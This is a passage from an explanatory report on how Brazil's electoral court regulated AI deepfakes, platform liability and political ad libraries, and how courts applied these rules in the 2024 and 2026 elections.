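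In 2022 the TSE gave itself the power to order platforms to remove false content within two hours, or one hour around polling day, with fines of R$100,000 to R$150,000 for each hour of delay. It could also extend a decision to identical content elsewhere. The prosecutor-general challenged those rules, and the Supreme Court upheld them in December 2023. That ruling is the best argument for the TSE's legal authority, but under the 2022 rules a platform could be fined only after receiving an order from the TSE.

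Article 105 also limits new sanctions. Final Article 9-E refers to administrative liability without naming a penalty, and final Article 9-H, which provides for a fine, does not mention Article 9-E. A judge would have to find the penalty in another law.

Santos, in a monograph for Rio de Janeiro's school for judges, compares the resolution with the Manila Principles, civil society standards on the liability of internet intermediaries. Both articles are hard to reconcile with those principles, which oppose compulsory removal without a court order. Instituto Sivis recommended going to court to have the provisions it examined declared unconstitutional, or pressing legislators to revoke the resolution after the elections.

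Under the law in 2024, the objection to the final Article 9-E was strong. The objection to the final Article 9-D was weaker, because a duty to act does not by itself determine who is liable if the platform fails to act.

#### What the 2025 ruling changed

On 26 June 2025 the Supreme Court held that Article 19 of the Marco Civil was partly unconstitutional because it did not protect fundamental rights and democracy well enough. Until Congress passes a new law:

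- platforms can generally be liable if they leave up criminal or otherwise unlawful content after a notice, without a court order
- a court order is still necessary for offences against honour, such as defamation
- the court presumes that platforms are liable for unlawful advertisements and boosted content, and for content spread by networks of bots, unless they show that they acted diligently and in reasonable time
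- platforms must prevent the mass circulation of certain very serious content, but are liable under this duty only for a systemic failure.

The ruling applies to future cases, and it makes an exception for electoral legislation and the TSE's own rules.

This removed most of the objection based on Article 19 for later elections, but it did not decide whether the TSE had the power to adopt the final version of Article 9-E in 2024. The exception also preserves electoral statutes, including Article 57-B, §4, so the conflict with the Elections Law remains. The TSE's rule is still stricter in one respect, because a single post can make a platform liable without a systemic failure or, on its wording, any prior notice.

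### Ad libraries and Google's withdrawal

Contributors had more success with public ad libraries, which let anyone see who is paying for political advertising. The rapporteur accepted three nearly identical proposals to turn the draft's general "transparency tools" into searchable, real-time repositories showing each advertisement's content, cost, buyer and target audience. She also accepted one proposal to include purchases of search keywords and another to deny accreditation to platforms that did not comply.

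The final Article 27-A contains all of these elements. Users must be able to search by keyword, subject and advertiser, and see how much an advertisement cost, how many people it reached and how the buyer chose the audience. Researchers and others must also be able to collect the data automatically through a dedicated interface.

The rapporteur rejected proposals to make platforms keep the data for four or seven years. The final text sets no minimum period, and it does not expressly require platforms to keep advertisements they have removed. Rocillo and Gomes had wanted the disclosure duties to fall on the buyer instead of the platform, but the rapporteur also rejected a proposal to do this.

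The rule covers much more than campaign advertising. Political content includes anything about elections, parties, office-holders, government proposals, bills or political rights, however the platform classifies it. The rule therefore covers an environmental group that pays to promote a post about a bill, even in a year without elections. Platforms that already sold boosting in Brazil had 60 days, until early May 2024, to comply.

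Google decided to stop selling political advertising in Brazil. In a statement quoted by Itabira Online, a local news site, the company said it would change its Google Ads policy in May because the electoral resolutions were coming into force. It also said it supported election integrity and would keep talking to the authorities.

Itabira Online linked Google's decision to stop selling political advertising to the restrictions on AI and the duties on false content. The ad library requirement is a more likely reason. The resolution took effect on 4 March, but the deadline for the library fell in May, and a company that sells no political advertising does not need a library. Google did not name a particular article of the resolution in its statement.

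The withdrawal also reduced the practical effect of the disputed ban on buying an opponent's name as a search keyword, since the country's dominant search engine would no longer sell political advertising.

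## How did the rules work in the 2024 elections, and what changed for 2026?

In the best-documented cases from 2024, regional courts applied the deepfake ban less strictly than its wording required. They often asked how convincing, damaging or widespread a clip was. For the 2026 general elections, the TSE kept the ban and gave platforms more duties, but in September 2026 it adopted a narrower definition of a deepfake.

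### How regional courts applied the rules

Leite and Azeredo (2025), in *A regulamentação do uso da inteligência artificial pela Resolução-TSE n. 23.732/2024*, searched the decisions of the regional electoral courts for the phrase "inteligência artificial". They covered March to December 2024 and included only rulings by panels, leaving out decisions by a single judge. The search returned 310 rulings, some of which did not discuss the resolution. They examined eight in more depth:

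| State | Material | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Maranhão | Fake television bulletin, sent on WhatsApp, saying that a town's councillors had turned up after three years missing | Lawful: a joke, without sophisticated manipulation |
| São Paulo | Instagram video by Ricardo Nunes, a candidate for mayor, showing his rival Pablo Marçal in a prison cell | Lawful: superimposed images, not misleading AI |
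| Paraná | Photographs of a public parade with candidates and party logos added | Unlawful: implied that the people shown supported the party |
| Sergipe | Video in WhatsApp groups with a candidate's faked voice praising an opponent | No breach: no evidence that it spread widely |
| Maranhão | Instagram video with faked audio in which a candidate's allies confess to corruption | Unlawful: defamatory and potentially damaging |
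| Maranhão | Video with faked audio of a woman planning to run for mayor, in an open WhatsApp group of over 700 people | Unlawful: false, and an early attempt to turn voters against her |
| Pernambuco | Videos on Instagram and WhatsApp accusing a mayor and a councillor of crimes | Unlawful: obviously faked voices, widely forwarded |
| Minas Gerais | Council candidate's video with allegedly faked audio | Judgment annulled: no expert had examined the audio |

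The Sergipe ruling departs furthest from the text of the rules. The court accepted that someone had faked the candidate's voice. The deepfake ban has no minimum audience, but the judges relied on TSE case law that messages in WhatsApp groups are not irregular campaigning unless they spread widely or put candidates on an unequal footing. In Pernambuco, WhatsApp's "frequently forwarded" notice helped prove that a video had spread.

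From the eight cases, Leite and Azeredo drew four questions that the courts asked:

- Was the content false, misleading or offensive, or was it acceptable criticism?
- Was it a crude joke that anyone would recognise, or could it mislead people?
- Did it circulate in a small private group or more widely?
- Did the case need expert evidence?

Only the last question follows from the wording of the deepfake ban. The judges took the others from older case law or from the separate ban on misleading fabrications. They did not always answer them the same way. In the Maranhão case about the supposed confessions, the court said lawyers might find the editing crude, but that the town's 45,160 voters had very different levels of education.

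The Minas Gerais case shows how hard it was to impose the heaviest penalties. The local judge barred the candidate from elections for eight years, ordered that she lose any seat she took up as a substitute, and fined her R$50,000. The regional court annulled these penalties because it could not tell whether anyone had used AI on the audio. The judges in Pernambuco needed no expert because the fakes were obvious. Convincing fakes are therefore harder to punish than clumsy ones, although they are more likely to deceive voters.

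Leite and Azeredo concluded that the resolution gave judges the legal basis they needed to act against false and offensive AI content. The cases support that conclusion. However, Leite and Azeredo chose them for their legal interest, so they do not show how often courts enforced the rules. The search also missed any ruling that used only the word "deepfake". None of the eight cases decided whether a platform was liable under the final version of Article 9-E.

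The TSE was stricter in a case from the 2024 race for mayor of Fortaleza. On 8 May 2026 the TSE (2026) unanimously dismissed an appeal by one of the candidates, Evandro Leitão, against a single judge's decision that had reversed the regional court. According to the summary of the judge's decision, which the TSE reproduced in its ruling, the deepfake ban has an "objective nature" and a fine applies. This suggests that a breach does not depend on the campaign's intention or the clip's effect.

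### Few AI videos on TikTok

Court rulings cover only material that someone complained about. Transparência Eleitoral Brasil, an election observation group, looked for AI content directly. It chose short videos on TikTok partly because Meta had announced that CrowdTangle, a free tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram, would close in August 2024. Researchers needed Meta's approval to use the replacement.

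The study ran from 4 September to 28 October 2024. Santano explains in *Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras* that the observers followed 975 accounts belonging to candidates, influencers and media channels. They also searched TikTok for terms such as "deepfakes" combined with "election", and worked with another project that monitored AI. They then used TrueMedia, a free detection tool, to estimate whether each video contained AI.

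They found only 20 suspected AI videos. Most were humorous or satirical, and none had a wide enough impact to affect a contest. Santano classed all 20 as "electorally indifferent", meaning of no concern to the electoral courts. *Construindo Consensos*, by researchers at IDP, calls this concept the "master key" to the limits of the courts' jurisdiction. But Santano warned that such videos could still break other laws. Some were jokes about a romance between Marçal and Tabata Amaral, another candidate for mayor of São Paulo, which could amount to political violence against women.

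The results are weak evidence that the resolution was initially effective, though Santano took them as confirmation. The ban may have deterred campaigns, but perhaps few of them wanted to use AI, or the observers missed most of the AI videos. Someone who wants to pass off a fake as real is unlikely to tag it "deepfake", so keyword searches tend to find jokes and discussion. The study also left out WhatsApp, which featured in half of the eight court cases, and did not measure how many campaigns labelled their AI content.

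Calling satire indifferent is also hard to reconcile with the 2024 text, which had no exception for parody. Santano, like several regional courts, applied a narrower rule than the TSE had written.

### The February 2026 hearings

The TSE held hearings for the 2026 general elections from 3 to 5 February and discussed campaigning on the second day. Cármen Lúcia was by then the court's president, and Nunes Marques, the new vice-president, was the rapporteur. According to the vote printed with the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), the court received 326 contributions on campaigning, compared with 397 two years earlier, when the count included some from judges and experts.

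For the 2026 rules, the court again heard speakers and took written proposals online. It also held a separate hearing in Belém for Indigenous peoples, the first of its kind. But it had less time to consider what people said. It voted unanimously on 2 March 2026, 26 days after the hearing on campaigning, compared with 33 days in 2024.

IRIS, the internet research institute that had also commented in 2024, complained that people could comment only on newly proposed text. In 2024 anyone could ask the court to delete a provision or add a new subject, although it often refused. The restriction made some sense for a resolution already in force, but it meant that people could discuss only changes to the total deepfake ban and the platform liability rule, which the public had never seen in draft.

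Cármen Lúcia had counted how many proposals the court used, used in part or did not use, while Nunes Marques said only that the text incorporated some of them. He was more open about the judges' own additions. He said a new duty for platforms to write compliance plans came from the members of the court, and he named Gilmar Mendes, Villas Bôas Cueva and Azevedo Marques in particular.

### What Resolution 23.755/2026 changed

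The new resolution amended the 2024 rules, keeping labels compulsory and leaving the deepfake ban unchanged. *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a mixture of important advances and problematic points.

#### The last three days

From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it ends, nobody may publish, republish or boost new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure, even if the content is labeled. Nunes Marques said the aim was to prevent unwelcome surprises at the most critical point of the election, when a victim has little time to reply.

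This ban is wider than the deepfake ban because it covers still images and applies regardless of whether the content helps or harms anyone. It may also cover some ordinary campaign material, because the court did not extend the labelling duty's exemptions for quality adjustments and customary montages to the new paragraph. For example, a new AI-made picture of two candidates side by side needs no label on the Monday before a Sunday election but is apparently unlawful on the Friday.

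#### New duties for platforms

The TSE closed the gap in its 2024 liability rule, which did not mention deepfakes. A platform is now jointly liable if it fails to take down synthetic content that breaks *any* of the resolution's bans, and the court added two more cases:

- content identical or substantially equivalent to something the electoral courts have already ordered offline, if the platform knows of the decision
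- political violence against women.

Platforms must also give candidates and parties a dedicated way to report breaches. Those that sell boosting must provide a field where the advertiser can declare the use of AI. Rocillo and Gomes asked in 2024 for buyers to make a similar declaration.

The rules cover **AI assistants** for the first time. Companies may not let their assistants rank, recommend or prioritise candidates, express opinions on them or advise people how to vote, even when a user asks. The assistants also may not create sexual images of candidates. The ban on suggesting candidates is so broad that a cautious company would refuse to list those who support a new hospital, though a voter who asked might reasonably expect the names.

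The compliance plan must set out what the platform will do under each listed article, with deadlines and measurable indicators. A platform without a plan cannot get the accreditation it needs to sell political boosting. That restriction has little effect on a company that no longer sells political advertising, such as Google, which decided to stop in 2024.

Users gained some protection against mistaken removals. Platforms must act without a court order in four kinds of cases, including false claims about the voting system, but they must give the user reasons and a chance to appeal. The user can also ask a court to restore the post. These protections would help in a situation Leite and Azeredo had described, where a candidate falsely reports an embarrassing old video as AI-made and the platform removes it for fear of a penalty.

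#### Proving that content is fake

Two other changes address the problem in the Minas Gerais case. Electoral courts may now make agreements under which universities and other bodies provide experts in digital forensics. A judge may also reverse the burden of proof when manipulation would be too hard for the complainant to show. The person accused must then show how and at what stages of production they used AI, and that the information is true.

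A campaign that made the video should have the original files, but someone who only forwarded it probably does not have them and could struggle to prove that a genuine recording is authentic.

### What counts as a deepfake?

The case that led the TSE to define the term more precisely began at the Liberal Party (PL) convention on 25 July 2026. At the convention, which was streamed on YouTube, the party showed an AI-generated version of former president Jair Bolsonaro endorsing his son Flávio for the presidency. Correio Braziliense (2026) reported that Bolsonaro was under house arrest, serving a sentence for leading an attempted coup.

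A federation of three parties, including President Lula's Workers' Party, asked the TSE for an urgent order against the video, arguing that it was early campaigning and an unlawful deepfake. Correio Braziliense's *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE* (2026) reported that Alexandre de Moraes, now speaking as a Supreme Court judge, and Nunes Marques, by then the TSE's president, already held opposing views. More than 50 other cases could depend on the ruling, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026).

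#### The ruling

On 1 September the court rejected the request by four votes to three. It also set criteria for what counts as a deepfake in future cases, listed in Terra's *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha* (2026). The content must be synthetic, be realistic enough to confuse voters, and create or alter the image or voice of a living, dead or fictional person. Stylised avatars and unrealistic drawings or caricatures are not deepfakes. The ban applies only to electoral propaganda.

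Nunes Marques argued that the convention was a closed event even though it was streamed. *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio por vídeo de Bolsonaro* (Abrão, 2026) quotes him distinguishing support addressed to party members from propaganda aimed at the electorate. He saw no sign that the party had used AI to get around the law. André Mendonça, Dias Toffoli and Antonio Carlos Ferreira agreed with him.

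Villas Bôas Cueva, Azevedo Marques and Estela Aranha dissented. They thought the video became unlawful when the party streamed it on social media, even if it was lawful inside the convention. Cueva would also have kept realism out of the definition and asked only whether synthetic content was meant to help or harm a candidacy. Azevedo Marques said the resolution already contained a broad ban.

Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026) reports a separate five-to-two vote on limiting the ban to propaganda, with Cueva and Azevedo Marques in the minority. AP's *Brazil's electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (2026) reports the same vote count for the definition. Both may be right, since Terra reports that the same two judges objected to the definition.

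#### How far it narrows the 2024 text

The wording of the final Article 9-C gives some support for limiting the deepfake rule to electoral propaganda. The article's opening refers to electoral propaganda, and the paragraph on deepfakes belongs to the same article, though it does not repeat the phrase. Nothing in the wording supports the realism test. The deadline for amending the resolution for that year's election had passed in March, so the TSE changed the rule by interpretation in the middle of the campaign.

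The dissenters seem to have the better argument about the stream. A party does not need a public broadcast to reach its own members, and an endorsement from a former president interests many voters outside the party. The majority left room for a different result in another case. Under its ruling, a stream does not automatically turn an endorsement into early campaigning, but judges must look at the content, language, audience and context.

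The new definition removes the results of the ban that were hardest to defend. A crude video of a singing mayor or a cartoon mascot with a synthetic voice would now probably be lawful if labelled. A singer's cloned voice endorsing a candidate would still be unlawful in a campaign advertisement, because it sounds like a real recording. But the campaign could argue that a clip opening with a clear AI notice confuses nobody. The success of that argument depends on whether judges assess the clip's appearance alone or its likely effect on someone who has heard the notice.

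Judges must now decide how realistic a clip is, which the total ban did not require. Several regional courts had already been doing this since 2024.

### The October 2026 elections

By 3 October 2026, the day before the first round, the electoral courts had more than 9,500 cases on disinformation and digital campaigning, compared with 3,400 in the same period of 2022, according to *Processos sobre desinformação e propaganda digital triplicam nas eleições de 2026* (Spagnuolo, 2026). Both figures include many disputes that don't involve AI.

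Decisions on deepfakes also increased by 356% in 2026, according to Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* (2026). Researchers at IDP and the legal database Jusbrasil found 403 such decisions since 2020. Leite and Azeredo found 310 rulings that mentioned AI in ten months of 2024 alone, so many of those rulings were probably about something other than deepfakes. The increase may mean there were more deepfakes, but rival campaigns also had clearer rules to cite and two years' experience of using them.

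The pressure continued into the run-off between Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro. On 22 October, Meio News' *TSE bate recorde com 804 ações na reta final do 2º turno* (2026) reported that the TSE had a record 804 cases, with deepfakes and the campaigns' use of WhatsApp channels posing particular challenges.
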